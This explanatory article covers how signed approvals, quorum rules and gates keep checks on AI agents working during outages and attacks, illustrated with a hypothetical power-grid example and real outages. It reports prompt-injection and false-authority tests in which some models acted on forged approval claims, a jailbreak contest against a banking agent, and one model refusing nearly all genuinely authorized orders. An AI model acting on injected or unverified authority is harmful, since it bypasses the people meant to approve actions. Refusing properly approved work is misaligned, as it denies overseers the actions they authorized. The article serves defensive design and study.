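# Keeping authorization checks on AI systems working under attack or outage

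## What does it mean for an AI system to verify an authorization, and how can the check fail?

An authorization check determines whether a given party may take a given action at a given moment. Authentication comes earlier and establishes who the party is. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops digital identity standards, applies both ideas to AI agents. An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose actions and then carries them out on other systems. It may have the access it needs to release a payment, delete a database or open a circuit breaker. Whoever deploys it will want some of those actions to wait until the right people have agreed.

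Those people, or the offices they hold, are the authorities. An authority gives an approval, which is a signed statement that the agent may take one exact action or any action in a defined class. A gate, which is a component outside the AI model, checks the approval and allows or blocks the action. The check has to keep working when servers fail, storms cut links or officials are asleep, and when attackers forge approvals or take control of the officials who give them. Engineers have four main tools for this. A threshold signature is a single signature that several holders of key shares must make together. A quorum rule requires several separate authorities to agree. A credential is a signed permission that the system stores and can check by itself until it expires. Redundant channels give an approval more than one route to the gate.

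### Why the question arises for AI

Human staff provide an authorization check that nobody had to design, because they can refuse orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, argues that reluctance to follow illegal orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history, and that AI could remove it. Even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers. If AI systems could replace them, a leader could push for systems that obey only him, with the plausible justification that heads of state often command the armed forces. War or a natural disaster would make this easier by reducing scrutiny of new systems.

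The argument concerns AI far more capable than any that existed when they wrote, and it rests on incentives, history and invented scenarios, since no such coup has happened. But their proposed remedy does not depend on the forecast being right. They write that no single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup. One way to arrange this is to keep the human hierarchy, with each junior officer commanding a small group of autonomous weapons, so that a general can direct many of them only through human subordinates. Another is to have a large group of weapons act together but take orders only after several officials approve. Larger changes in strategic objectives would need more approvers, and perhaps a court could veto unlawful orders.

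Davidson and colleagues extend the idea beyond the military. AI systems that do AI research could refuse work that might produce models without safeguards unless several people approve it, and projects that use a lot of computing power could require more signatures. AI companies could have strong independent boards, and countries could share decisions by treaty. Davidson and colleagues consider contracts between companies and governments especially promising, because a contract can give each side a veto over dangerous projects and is comparatively easy to put in place. They say they are very uncertain about which rules would work best.

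The obvious objection, which they raise themselves, is that leaders have legitimate authority and an AI system will often lack the context to judge whether an order is legal. In a constitutional crisis, the authorities may disagree about the law. Requiring several approvals avoids part of this problem, because the system only has to decide whether the right people approved the order, not whether it is lawful. A machine can answer much of that narrower question by arithmetic. The approvers make the legal judgment instead, so attackers have reason to target their keys and their attention.

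### One order, from signature to action

In a hypothetical country, an AI agent runs the national electricity grid. It balances supply and demand by itself, but it may disconnect a region only if enough of five offices approve: the energy ministry, the regulator, the grid control room, a duty judge and a parliamentary officer. A quorum rule sets how many must sign. Disconnecting a region can stop an overload from bringing down the whole grid, but it would also let a minister black out a city where his opponents are gathering.

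People already plan for similar cases. South discusses an agent that manages a city's water network within fixed limits on reservoir levels and pressure and must pass any high-consequence decision outside those limits to a human operator.

On a winter evening a transmission line fails, and at 18:40 the agent proposes to disconnect the eastern region for ninety minutes. Software writes the proposal as a structured record and computes its hash, a short, fixed-length string that identifies the record's contents. Changing ninety minutes to ninety days would change the hash. The record needs a standard layout because two computers that wrote the same proposal with its fields in a different order would get different hashes.

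Each office then signs. It holds a pair of mathematically related keys, and in the scheme that NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) sets out for US federal agencies, the private key makes signatures and the public key checks them. The office keeps the private key secret and can publish the other. If m is the text of the approval and H is the hash function, the office computes

signature = Sign(private key, H(m))

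and the gate, which has received some text m′ that may or may not equal m, computes

Verify(public key, H(m′), signature) = valid or invalid.

A signature check passes only if the text is unchanged and the signature was made with the matching private key. The check's reliability depends on that key staying secret, and NIST warns that a product that follows the signature standard can still be insecure.

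A signature over only "yes, disconnect the east" would be nearly useless, because an attacker could keep it and present it again next month, so the signed text needs more detail. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) gives one of the more complete lists of fields to include. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone may submit to the body that standardises internet protocols. It comes from one company and is still in progress. The table below adapts its fields to the grid and adds a row for approvals that cover a class of actions.

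| Field | In the grid example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action, as a hash | Disconnect the eastern region at 18:45 for 90 minutes | An attacker attaches the signature to another disconnection |
| Scope, if the approval covers a class | Any one region, for at most two hours, in a declared emergency | The agent stretches the permission to cases nobody considered |
| Policy, as a hash | The exact version of the disconnection rules | An approval under old rules satisfies newer, stricter ones |
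| Audience | The address of the gate that should act on it | An approval meant for one gate works at another |
| Approver | The duty judge | One office counts twice |
| One-time number | A long random number, new for each signature | The same approval works again |
| Attempt number | A random number shared by all the signatures for this request | Signatures from separate requests add up to a quorum nobody gave |
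| Issue and expiry times | 18:41 to 18:56 | Last winter's approval still opens breakers |

The attempt number, the least obvious of these, prevents signatures from separate attempts from being combined. Suppose the judge signs a request on Monday, the control room withdraws it, and the ministry signs an identical request on Tuesday. Without the shared number, somebody who kept both signatures could present them as one joint decision. Schrock requires the gate's side, or a party it trusts, to issue the number, because an attacker who could choose it could make the numbers match. The fifteen-minute window in the table comes from the draft's sample approval for a $2.4 million bank transfer.

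The signed approvals travel to the gate over networks that the offices may not control. Someone who controls the network can read, delay, copy or discard an approval, but can't alter it without invalidating the signature. An approval that is delayed too long expires, and the gate can detect a copy by its one-time number. So an attacker on the network can stop a genuine approval from arriving, but can't create a false one if the signatures and fields are sound. To get a false approval accepted, the attacker would have to compromise the offices or the gate.

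At the gate, software recomputes the hash of the action the agent is about to take and compares it with the hash in each approval. It checks every signature against the public key on file for that office, and confirms that current policy names those signers and that enough of them signed. It also checks the time and compares the audience, the policy version and the attempt number with values it holds independently. Schrock allows only three results. "Satisfied" means every test passed. "Refuse" means something definitely failed to match, such as an approval for the wrong region. "Indeterminate" means the gate could not finish the check, perhaps because it could not fetch the current list of withdrawn keys. The designer must choose whether an indeterminate result blocks the action (failing closed) or allows it (failing open).

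The gate therefore depends on an accurate clock, a correct list of public keys, the current policy, and a record of the numbers already used, as well as the five offices. The record matters most in a crisis. The gate has to look up a number and mark it as used in a single step, or two copies that arrive together will both pass. Two gates that do not share a record can each accept the same approval once, which is why Schrock does not claim to prevent reuse across independent systems. Many designs also split the gate itself. South recommends the established pattern, in which an enforcement point intercepts the request and a separate decision point applies the policy and returns "permit" or "deny". This lets security staff manage policy in one place, but it adds another component that can fail.

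If the gate's check passes, the breakers open. The check establishes only that enrolled keys signed this action, under this policy, within this time window. Schrock acknowledges that checking a stored approval offline does not show that the keys are still valid, that nobody has used the approval elsewhere, that the signers understood it, or that the order was legal or safe. In the grid example, the legal question is answered only if the duty judge considers it before signing.

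### Two kinds of error, and what causes them

The gate can fail in two ways. A false refusal blocks an order that the authorities properly authorized, so the eastern region stays connected and the overload spreads to the rest of the country. A false acceptance lets the system carry out an order that they did not properly authorize, causing the blackout the minister wanted.

False refusals come mostly from lost contact. In an outage, something stops working, such as the regulator's signing server. In a partition, both sides keep running but cannot reach each other, as when a fallen tree cuts the cable and the ministry's signature never gets to the gate. In a denial-of-service attack, someone cuts off contact deliberately, by flooding a server with traffic or by controlling the service that carries requests to the officials. Schrock, in the June 2026 version of the draft, concedes that whoever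 takes over that service can deny approvals at will but cannot forge one. In all three cases the gate receives no signature, and it has no sure way to distinguish an accident from an attack.

These faults also tend to occur together. The grid is most likely to need an emergency disconnection when the power is already failing, and the officials' phones and networks run on that power. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one fault or attack disables or compromises several supposedly independent parts at once.

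False acceptances come from forgery and capture. Forgery makes an approval look genuine without the authority's consent. An attacker who cannot break the mathematics may target the list of public keys instead. If he can enter his own key under the judge's name, his signature will pass every test. Schrock therefore insists that the organisation, not the company running the approval service, should control the list, or that a second party should countersign each new entry. Software companies like to advertise formal proofs for such systems, so it matters what the proofs cover. The June version listed the key directory and the procedure for several approvers among the parts that its formal models did not yet include, and the grid relies on both.

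Capture means that an attacker controls a real authority, its key or its signing equipment. A thief may steal the regulator's signing device, though the theft is less useful if the device requires a fingerprint or a PIN. Somebody may threaten the judge. Two officials may collude, or one person may turn out to control two of the enrolled identities. A gate cannot detect any of this, because the signatures are real. Schrock uses the phrase "gravest risk" only for a less visible method, in which the screen shows the official one action while the device signs another. The parliamentary officer reads "test disconnection of a substation" but signs an order to disconnect a whole region. Showing the details on a second screen that the same operator does not control makes this harder, but cryptography cannot prove what a person saw.

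Tired officials produce much the same result without an attacker. South expects people who face a stream of permission requests to start approving by reflex. Schrock advises keeping signatures for rare, high-risk actions and watching for approvals that come back faster than anyone could have read the request. Disconnecting a region is rare enough to require signatures, but if five officials had to sign every adjustment to a power station's output, made every few minutes, they would soon approve requests without checking them.

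Capture and partition can each cause both false refusals and false acceptances. A captured office can refuse to sign, and if its signature is required, one corrupt official can block every honest order. If the authorities withdraw a stored permission while a partition cuts off the gate, the gate will keep accepting it. Exposure is how much the system can still do in that interval, measured in time or number of actions.

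Making approval easier reduces false refusals but increases false acceptances. If any one of the five offices could order a disconnection alone, a genuine order would get through with four offices unreachable, but an attacker would need to capture only one. If all five had to sign, an attacker would have to capture all of them, but a single dead phone would stop a genuine order. Rules requiring two, three or four signatures fall between these extremes on both errors. Better-protected keys and more reliable links can reduce both errors, but for a given set of offices and links, requiring fewer signatures also means an attacker needs to capture fewer offices.

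## What should the system do when it cannot complete the check?

At 18:42, three minutes before the agent in the grid example is due to disconnect the eastern region, the storm brings down the line between the gate and the five offices. The gate already holds enough valid signatures but can no longer check whether anyone has withdrawn one, so the result is what Schrock calls indeterminate.

### Why a cut-off gate cannot avoid both errors

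The gate cannot distinguish between two versions of that evening. In one, the offices stand by their order. In the other, the duty judge learns at 18:43 that the ministry invented the overload and revokes her approval, but the revocation never crosses the broken line. The gate has the same messages and stored lists in both cases, so it will do the same thing in both. Opening the breakers is a false acceptance if the judge revoked her approval, and keeping them closed is a false refusal if she did not.

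Better software can't solve this problem, because the gate can't get the information it needs while the connection is down. Randomizing the decision doesn't help either. If the gate opens the breakers with probability p, it makes a false acceptance with probability p when the action is unauthorized and a false refusal with probability 1 − p when it is authorized, and these add up to one whatever p is. The same argument applies when a signature has not arrived, since the ministry may have refused to sign or may have signed just after the line fell.

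Database designers met the same problem when they began to keep copies of data in several places. *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (Kleppmann, 2015) traces the trade-off to the 1970s, though it became famous only in the 2000s as CAP, short for consistency, availability and partition tolerance. In the version that Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved, consistency means that the copies behave like a single copy, so once a value changes, every later read returns the new one. Availability means that every working machine answers every request it receives. In their proof, one machine changes a value while a partition separates it from a second machine, which then receives a request for that value. The second machine cannot learn of the change, so it must either return the old value or not answer. For an authorization check, the change is the revocation and the read is the gate's lookup. Returning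 the old value is a false acceptance, and not answering leaves the order blocked.

Kleppmann thinks engineers rely too heavily on the theorem. Gilbert and Lynch's definition of availability sets no deadline, so a database may wait for repairs and then answer, and strictly only a partition that lasts forever forces the choice. A gate can rarely wait for repairs. The approvals expire at 18:56 and the overload may spread sooner, so a two-hour break does as much damage as an endless one. Kleppmann also argues that faults in most real networks heal, and that nobody on them can systematically destroy messages for an unlimited time. But someone who has deliberately cut the gate's line may be able to block messages for as long as it matters.

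### When proceeding is worth the risk

The theorem gives no help in choosing between the two errors. Let u be the chance that the order is invalid, because somebody forged it, revoked it or never had the authority to give it. Let H be the harm of obeying an invalid order and B the cost of refusing a valid one. Proceeding does harm only when the order is invalid, so its average cost is uH. The average cost of refusing is (1 − u)B. The gate should therefore proceed only if

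(1 − u)B > uH.

Suppose wrongly blacking out the eastern region would be 100 times as bad as failing to make a disconnection the grid needed, so H is 100 and B is 1. If one order in a thousand is invalid, the expected harm is 0.1 from proceeding and 0.999 from refusing, so the gate should open the breakers.

But one in a thousand is the rate of invalid orders among all orders, and the gate faces this choice only when the link has failed. Attackers cause some of those failures, so an order that arrives during one is more likely to be invalid. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers cut the link in half of their attempts and that natural outages affect 1% of orders. Out of 100,000 orders, 100 are invalid, and attackers cut the link for 50 of them. Of the 99,900 valid orders, 999 meet a natural outage. The gate therefore loses contact for 1,049 orders, of which 50 are invalid, so u is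 about 4.8%. The average loss is now about 4.8 from proceeding and 0.95 from refusing, so the gate should refuse an order that it should have obeyed at the ordinary rate.

The answer depends heavily on how often links fail by themselves. The table keeps the other numbers as they were.

| Valid orders that meet a natural outage | Chance that an order is invalid, given an outage | Proceed only if H is less than |
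|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 200 times B |
| 1% | 4.8% | 20 times B |
| 0.1% | 33% | 2 times B |

More reliable links make outages rarer, but they also give more reason to suspect an attack when one occurs. A known storm could explain a lost connection, so the gate could reasonably use the top row during one, although a patient attacker would wait for a storm.

Attackers will also adapt to the designer's choice. If they learn that the gate fails open, they have every reason to cut the link each time, which raises u to about 9% when natural outages are 1%. They also have every reason to try more often, which raises u further. If the gate fails closed, someone who wants to stop a genuine disconnection only has to cut the link. The designer then has to count the harm from refusals that an attacker chose and timed.

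The least reliable inputs are probably H and B. A blackout and a spreading overload hurt different people in different ways, so two careful officials could easily disagree by a factor of ten about the ratio between H and B, which is often enough to reverse the decision. It makes sense for the authorities to set these values in advance for each kind of action, when nobody is under pressure. The agent requesting the action should not estimate them.

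### The outage of 12 June 2025

Google and Cloudflare made different choices about this on the same day. Google's Service Control program checks whether each request to the company's cloud services is authorized and within the customer's quota. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), an affected customer's status page, reproduces Google's full incident report. Two weeks before the outage, Google had added a new quota check that lacked proper error handling. At about 10:45 Pacific time on the day of the outage, a policy with blank fields entered the tables that Service Control reads. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed repeatedly in every region.

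Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and finished switching off the faulty check within forty. But in some of the larger regions, the restarting programs overloaded the database they all read from, and one region took up to 2 hours 40 minutes to recover. ThousandEyes (2025), a network-monitoring company, found that services relying on Google Cloud could not obtain authorization during the outage. GitLab's *Incident Review* (2025) reports that the company's software-development platform was disrupted for 2 hours 56 minutes.

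Google promised to rebuild Service Control in separate modules so that it "fails open" when one of its checks breaks. This is easy to defend for a quota check. A customer who exceeds a limit for an hour uses some of Google's capacity, so H is small, while B includes the business of everyone who depends on Google's cloud. But Service Control also has a part in authorization, and Google did not say whether the promise covers that part. If a system let every request through whenever its authorization check crashed, attackers would have a reason to crash the check.

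Cloudflare, which sells network and security services to other companies, had made the opposite choice for logins. Hartman and Desai (2025), in *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025*, trace the outage to a storage system that ran partly on an outside cloud provider. They don't name the provider, but the incident began at 17:52 UTC, seven minutes after the faulty policy entered Google's tables. Cloudflare Access, which checks a person's identity before letting them into an application, could no longer fetch identities or policies. Cloudflare had built it to fail closed, so it refused every identity-based login during the outage of 2 hours 28 minutes, though most of those users were presumably authorized.

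Some checks at Cloudflare kept working. Access still accepted machines that logged in with service tokens or certificates, and in a related product some users who already held valid tokens had no trouble until they needed new ones. Accepting stored credentials like these is a middle course between failing open and failing closed.

Cloudflare's staff also chose to fail open in one place. Turnstile, the company's tool for telling people from bots, issues a token to each visitor who passes its test, and websites then ask Cloudflare to confirm the token. When the confirmation service began to fail, engineers used switches they had prepared to bypass the failing calls so that visitors would not get stuck. While the switches were on, an attacker could have used a valid token several times, which a gate's record of one-time numbers is meant to prevent. Bots still could not pass the test, so accepting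 this risk was probably reasonable for a website's visitors, but it would not be reasonable for an order to black out a region.

Hartman and Desai also report that an emergency override for WARP, Cloudflare's software for connecting staff devices, stopped working because it relied on the same storage that had failed. Cloudflare has promised to end its dependence on any single storage provider. For an AI system, the equivalent fault would be an emergency stop that depends on the server whose failure made the stop necessary.

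AI services already depend on their checks in the same way. Google Cloud (2026) reported that on 27 February 2026, a bad configuration change caused the safety-filtering service behind all its Gemini models to lose capacity. Customers received errors for almost two hours. The filter screens content rather than verifying who approved what, and Google did not describe the refusals as a deliberate policy. Still, customers lost the service because the check failed.

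### What happens when the connection returns

Reconnecting is also risky, because the agent may have stopped halfway through a task. Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?* discusses this problem in light of the roughly 24-hour Microsoft 365 outage of 12–13 November 2026. A hidden software fault surfaced when network traffic shifted and gateway capacity fell, and many customers lost access to email and the services that depend on it. PYMNTS's *Microsoft’s Outlook Outage Exposes Tech Dependencies CFOs Aren’t Pricing In* (2026) also described the disruption to Outlook as worldwide. Microsoft attributed the outage to a technical fault and ruled out a cyberattack or an AI agent as the cause.

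During the outage, Brazilian lawyers could not reliably receive the emailed codes they needed to file documents, so the National Council of Justice suspended procedural deadlines across the country for both days. This cut B in the decision rule nearly to zero, because refusing a lawyer does little harm if they can file next week. The council of Hamilton, New Zealand, kept its online counters closed through the weekend even though Microsoft was already restoring service, and reopened them one by one after its own checks. Grid operators can't postpone an overload, but many actions that AI agents take, such as payments and purchases, could wait a day.

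The main risk the commentary raises is a blind retry. In its hypothetical example, a hospital's purchasing agent orders medical supplies just before the connection drops. The supplier accepts the order, but the agent never gets the acknowledgement, so its record still shows the purchase as unconfirmed. When the connection returns, the agent may order a second shipment. Nobody has linked such an error to the November outage, and the commentary offers only an argument and this example as evidence. But a lost reply is enough to cause the problem, and on 17 November Microsoft began rolling out an agent that can follow up on recurring work by itself.

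In the grid example, suppose the agent sends its command at 18:45, the breakers open, and the confirmation is lost. The region should be reconnected at 20:15. If the link returns at 20:30 and the agent repeats the command, it could disconnect the region again after the emergency has passed. The expiry time on the original approvals would prevent this, as would the one-time numbers, which the gate has already marked as used. But a used number only proves that the gate let the command through, so if the command was lost between the gate and the breakers, the gate will refuse a repeat that should succeed.

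Engineers deal with this by making commands idempotent, so that carrying one out twice has the same effect as carrying it out once. Each command has its own number, and equipment that receives a repeat returns the first result without acting again. Eurasia Review notes that this works only if the equipment keeps the numbers for long enough and checks that the authorization is still current. If breakers erase the numbers after an hour, for example, the method fails in a two-hour outage. Before the agent resumes any high-impact action, somebody should also compare its records with what actually happened, by reading the breakers or telephoning the supplier.

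### Weapons that lose contact

Armies have had to write rules for this situation because an enemy will try to jam the link to a drone. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which set out Directive 3000.09, distinguishes semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a human operator has selected, from autonomous ones, which can select targets themselves once activated. The 2012 text required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles to ensure that, if communications degrade or fail, the weapon attacks only targets that an authorized operator had already selected.

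When a drone loses its link, its list of targets therefore stays fixed, and it may still attack one that its operator chose earlier. If the operator changes his mind after the link fails, he cannot tell the drone. The rule limits the false acceptances in the partition argument to targets that somebody once approved, but does not eliminate them.

The 2012 directive also addressed cases where failing to act could kill people. It allowed autonomous weapons under human supervision to select and engage targets, but never people, to defend crewed bases and vehicles against attacks that were too fast or too numerous. The Navy, for example, cannot wait for approval while a missile approaches a ship. Weapons outside the listed categories needed approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding.

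The Department of Defense replaced this text with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), so the 2012 clause on lost communications is better treated as an example of a design rule than as current policy. Some changes in the new version loosened the controls. Breaking Defense reported that it exempts from senior review certain operator-supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles, as long as they attack equipment and not people. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that it kept the old definition of an autonomous weapon. The directive does not require a human in the loop for every attack, according to Horowitz's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), though people often assume it does. A weapon permitted to choose its own targets isn't waiting for human approval when it fires, so there is no pending check on which it could fail closed if it loses its communications link.

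According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026), a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive so that AI respects operational authorities and the chain of command. That period ended on 3 September, but by 2 December there was still no public report of a new text. That day, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described the department's plans to establish a command for autonomous warfare, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

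### Stopping as the default, and where it does damage

Burak Oktenli, who studies the governance of autonomous systems, argues in a 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that a system should default to inaction. If a system acts unless somebody stops it, he reasons, anything it finishes before a person can react has in practice happened without authority, even though a commander will answer for it. He proposes that the system wait for a fixed period before any high-stakes action and abort if authorization has not arrived by the end. The check then needs no separate policy for outages, because the system aborts whether the link is down or an official hasn't signed.

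The numbers above also support his rule. If the gate aborts when it receives no response, cutting the link does not help an attacker push a false order through. The attacker can still block genuine orders that way, but for an action that kills people or blacks out a city, most designers would rather face an attacker who can only prevent the action than one who can trigger it.

Oktenli does not ask for this in every case. A system could collect sensor data or change position without asking, but a munition near protected civilian infrastructure would need a person's explicit approval to strike. If the system becomes less confident in its own inputs, it should hand the decision to a person. This amounts to setting H separately for each action, which is sensible. But the essay reports no trials, and in its main examples of high-stakes actions, the danger comes from acting. It also says little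 about how long the holding period should be, which matters because holding has the same effect as refusing if the harm from waiting arrives before the period ends.

In October 2026, a faulty safety interlock, rather than an approval requirement, blocked staff during a power failure at a Google data centre in the UK. Google Cloud reported that an underground cable fault cut one of the building's two main power feeds while the other was disconnected for repairs. The controller that should have started the generators did not, because its sensor sat upstream of the open breaker and still read live voltage on the disconnected feed. The controller also blocked the staff's remote attempt to transfer the building to another supply. Staff made the transfer another way, but the batteries, designed to last about five minutes, ran out first, and customers suffered disruption for more than six hours.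 Google has since fixed the controller and written a manual procedure that can be completed before the batteries run out. Staff practise it twice a shift.

The people at that site had the authority to act and had diagnosed the problem correctly, but a machine that defaulted to inaction overrode them because of a bad reading. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 US order that tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone system, and requires a signed explanation for every rejected request. The order concerns how quickly officials approve equipment and doesn't set a rule for a gate at the moment of firing. But it treats refusal as a decision that somebody must justify, and a fail-closed default can easily hide the fact that refusing is a decision.

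It is also not always obvious which option counts as inaction. Suppose the link fails at 19:00, when the eastern region has already been dark for fifteen minutes. If the gate leaves the breakers open until it hears from the offices, a ninety-minute blackout could become indefinite. Reconnecting the region at once could bring back the overload. The sensible choice is to reconnect at 20:15, as the offices signed, but the gate can do so only if the approval contained the end time as well as the start. An approval for an action that continues should state what happens if contact is never restored.

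For emergencies too fast for any approval, the 2012 directive suggests a workable pattern, which is to let the system take a narrow class of defensive actions by itself, limited in place and target. A grid operator could let the agent disconnect a single line for a few minutes when a meter that the gate reads directly shows current above a physical limit. A minister who wanted to black out a city would have to falsify the meters, and even then could disconnect only one line for a few minutes.

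## Should the model check the order itself, or a separate gate?

The grid agent is a language model, so it could check an order without a separate gate by reading the judge's message, deciding whether it seems genuine, and opening the breakers if it does. This would help in an outage, because the model could interpret an email or a phone transcript when the signing server is down. It might also recognize that a minister's order to disconnect a region is odd on a mild evening with power to spare, which a gate that only compares hashes would miss.

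A model can't verify a signature by reading it. It receives text such as "approved by the duty judge, signature valid", and anyone who can send the model text can write those words. If the model passes the signature to a program that does the arithmetic, the program performs the check and the model only chooses whether to follow the result.

The usual attack is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document that the agent will read. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a way around authorization. The model gives all the text in its context equal weight, so the attacker's instructions carry the user's authority. Filters and special training can cut the success rate to a few percent, but Surapani and colleagues don't think that is enough for irreversible actions, because an attacker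 can try again. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

### What models do with a claim of authority

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, tested how models respond to such claims. They distinguish between who can deliver a message to an agent, whose signatures are enough to approve an action, and which requests a tool will carry out. In their example, an agent hears that a $100 expense has been approved. Whoever passed on the message may have no right to approve expenses, and the agent can request the payment without being entitled to it.

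Each task in their tests has two versions, one where the claim is true and one where it is false. The agent receives the same message in both, so no model could tell them apart. The agent can request the protected action (the payment, in this example), take a safe step such as asking for confirmation, or do nothing. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Nemotron 3 Super 120B and Llama 4 Maverick, though not every experiment used all four.

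One experiment used 48 tasks and gave each model 240 cases in which the claim was false and the proof of approval was invalid. GPT-5.4 requested the protected action in 0.8% of them and Claude Sonnet 5 in none, but Nemotron requested it in 52.1% and Llama in 54.2%. The tool checked every proof itself and carried out none of the requests. Zhu and colleagues point out that this result was guaranteed, because the tool's code rejects invalid proofs. The request rates are more informative because they show how often an unprotected tool would have acted.

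The models also reacted to the wrong features of a message. In a test of three models on 60 tasks, no message carried real authorization. Llama chose the protected action for 98.3% of unsigned false claims. Nemotron did so for 50% of unsigned false claims and for none that came with a verified identity, so it seems to have been cautious about the wrong messages. Nemotron's rate rose to 83.3% when the message carried only meaningless metadata in the same format. Claude Sonnet 5 never chose the protected action.

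A model that always refuses can be as much of a problem in an emergency. In another experiment, which required two of three signers, Claude Sonnet 5 took the protected action in only 0.8% of the cases where the claim was true. A grid agent with that refusal rate would leave the eastern region connected almost every time, no matter how many offices had signed. The tasks were synthetic, so none of these rates predicts how often a deployed agent would err. But the rates differ so much between models that changing the model could change the security of the whole system.

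Models were better at catching defects they could see. Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of spoiling a proof, and only reusing an old proof sharply reduced requests in at least three of the four models. The drop was 73 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 3 for Llama. A model can notice an old date in the text but has no way to notice that a signature doesn't match its key.

A message's wording mattered more than its route. When the final message stayed the same, none of 27 comparisons between routes showed a large effect. When other agents along the route could rewrite the message, switching between two layouts in one setting changed the share of false claims acted on by 33 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 17 for Claude Sonnet 5, and 7 or less for the other two models. This is a good reason for the offices to sign the structured record itself, because a relay that rewords it will change the hash.

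### When a valid signature supports a false claim

The gate has a weakness of its own, which is that it accepts any claim with enough genuine signatures. Zhu and colleagues measure this with what they call the authority cut:

authority cut = size of the smallest group of signers whose approval satisfies the policy.

The cut is the smallest number of signers an attacker must capture to get a false claim through. It is one if a single signature is enough and two if the policy needs two of three signers. In the grid example, a rule that any three of the five offices must sign has a cut of three. If the government later adds an emergency shortcut that lets the ministry and the control room act together, the cut falls to two, even though the three-of-five rule remains in force. Alternative routes to approval make false refusals rarer, but the cut depends on the route that needs the fewest signers.

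The measure assumes that different people control the keys, that honest signers sign only claims they have evidence for, and that the gate cannot check the facts independently. If one official secretly holds two keys, the real cut is smaller than it appears from the policy. The section on quorums covers how to choose the number of signers.

Zhu and colleagues tested the idea in 960 trials, giving Llama 80 tasks under three signing policies. No false claim led to an action when the attacker controlled fewer signers than the cut, but every false claim did when the attacker controlled exactly as many. Llama also completed every task in which the claim was true.

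These results are weaker than they look, because only Llama took part. Claude Sonnet 5 and Nemotron failed the pilot, which required certain behaviour as well as correctly formatted output. Zhu and colleagues admit that this requirement could exclude cautious models. Llama's perfect record below the cut is also weak evidence of good judgment, since it requested the protected action in more than half of the invalid-proof cases in the other experiment. The gate's results should carry over to other models, because whether a set of signatures satisfies a policy doesn't depend on which model made the request.

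Zhu and colleagues suggest combining signature checks with an independent check of the facts, but did not test this. For the grid, the gate could check the meters as well as the signatures. A captured ministry and two captured allies would then still need a real or faked overload to get an order through.

### Gates for payments and robots

Software companies have started to sell gates of this kind. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes the Open Agent Passport, in which each agent carries a signed list of what it may do, such as making payments of up to $5,000. Whenever the model requests an action, the software that runs the agent pauses until a policy program returns a decision.

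Uchibeke's company ran a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorized transfers. On the easiest level, where the policy permitted nearly everything, 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) succeeded. On the hardest level, which had a $5,000 prize, none of 879 succeeded. But the hardest policy gave the agent no capabilities and a spending limit of zero, so the gate would have refused an honest transfer too. The contest therefore doesn't measure how well the gate separates good orders from bad ones, but it does give a rough measure of the model's own resistance, since the model never requested a transfer in about a quarter of the attempts on the easiest level.

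The product also lacks some features the grid would need. Uchibeke notes that the specification includes a way to send a decision to a human, but the reference software does not yet. The program also judges each request separately, so an agent could make a series of small permitted transfers that add up to an amount the policy would refuse as a single transfer. A grid agent could similarly disconnect a region one district at a time.

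A robot's action can be physically safe but unauthorized. Chepuri and Srivastava (2026), in *AuthGuard-R*, describe a hospital robot ordered to take medicine to Station 101. Its camera reads a printed notice that the station is closed and that packages should go to Station 103. The robot can get there without hitting anything, so a safety check would pass the new route, but nobody with authority chose it. In their design, the operator signs a mission that names the robot, the permitted actions, objects and places, and an expiry time. One gate compares every proposed action with the signed mission, another checks physical safety, and the robot moves only if both accept.

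Chepuri and Srivastava then planted instructions like the notice in the inputs of two models that plan a robot's actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the planted instruction in 23 of 120 trials, and Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, did so in 86 of 120. The gate rejected all 109 unauthorized actions. The trials had no robot or simulator, and the software only compared planned actions with the mission. They also built 11 unauthorized actions that were physically safe and 7 legitimate ones. The safety check alone let all 11 through, as intended, while the two gates together blocked them and passed the 7 legitimate actions.

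The most useful result came from an early run in which the gate let a robot return to its base when it should not have, because whoever wrote the mission had left out the condition that its battery must be low. The gate had enforced the policy exactly as written. When Chepuri and Srivastava added the condition and replayed the action, the gate rejected it. The gate could also wrongly approve an action if the software that translates the model's output confuses two objects, or if the robot's positioning system puts it in the wrong room, and a signature can't correct any of these errors.

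Surapani and colleagues compare six places for a gate, from just beside the model to inside the service that carries out the action. A gate near the model has access to the task and the reasons for a request, but the agent may be able to reach the tool another way. A gate at the tool is much harder to get around, but it may receive only a credential and a command. A gate at the breakers, for example, would receive "open breaker 14" and nothing about the storm. The signed record solves much of this problem because it arrives with the command and lists the purpose, limits and approvers.

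They recommend checks at several layers, and a model can reasonably be one of them as long as it can't approve anything. Whether it should be able to block an order is a harder question. Llama's behaviour suggests that its objections would be rare, while Claude Sonnet 5's behaviour suggests that a model veto could stop nearly every genuine order. For an emergency disconnection, it seems better for the agent to attach its doubts to the proposal at 18:40, so the five offices can read them before they sign.

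### When the gate itself fails

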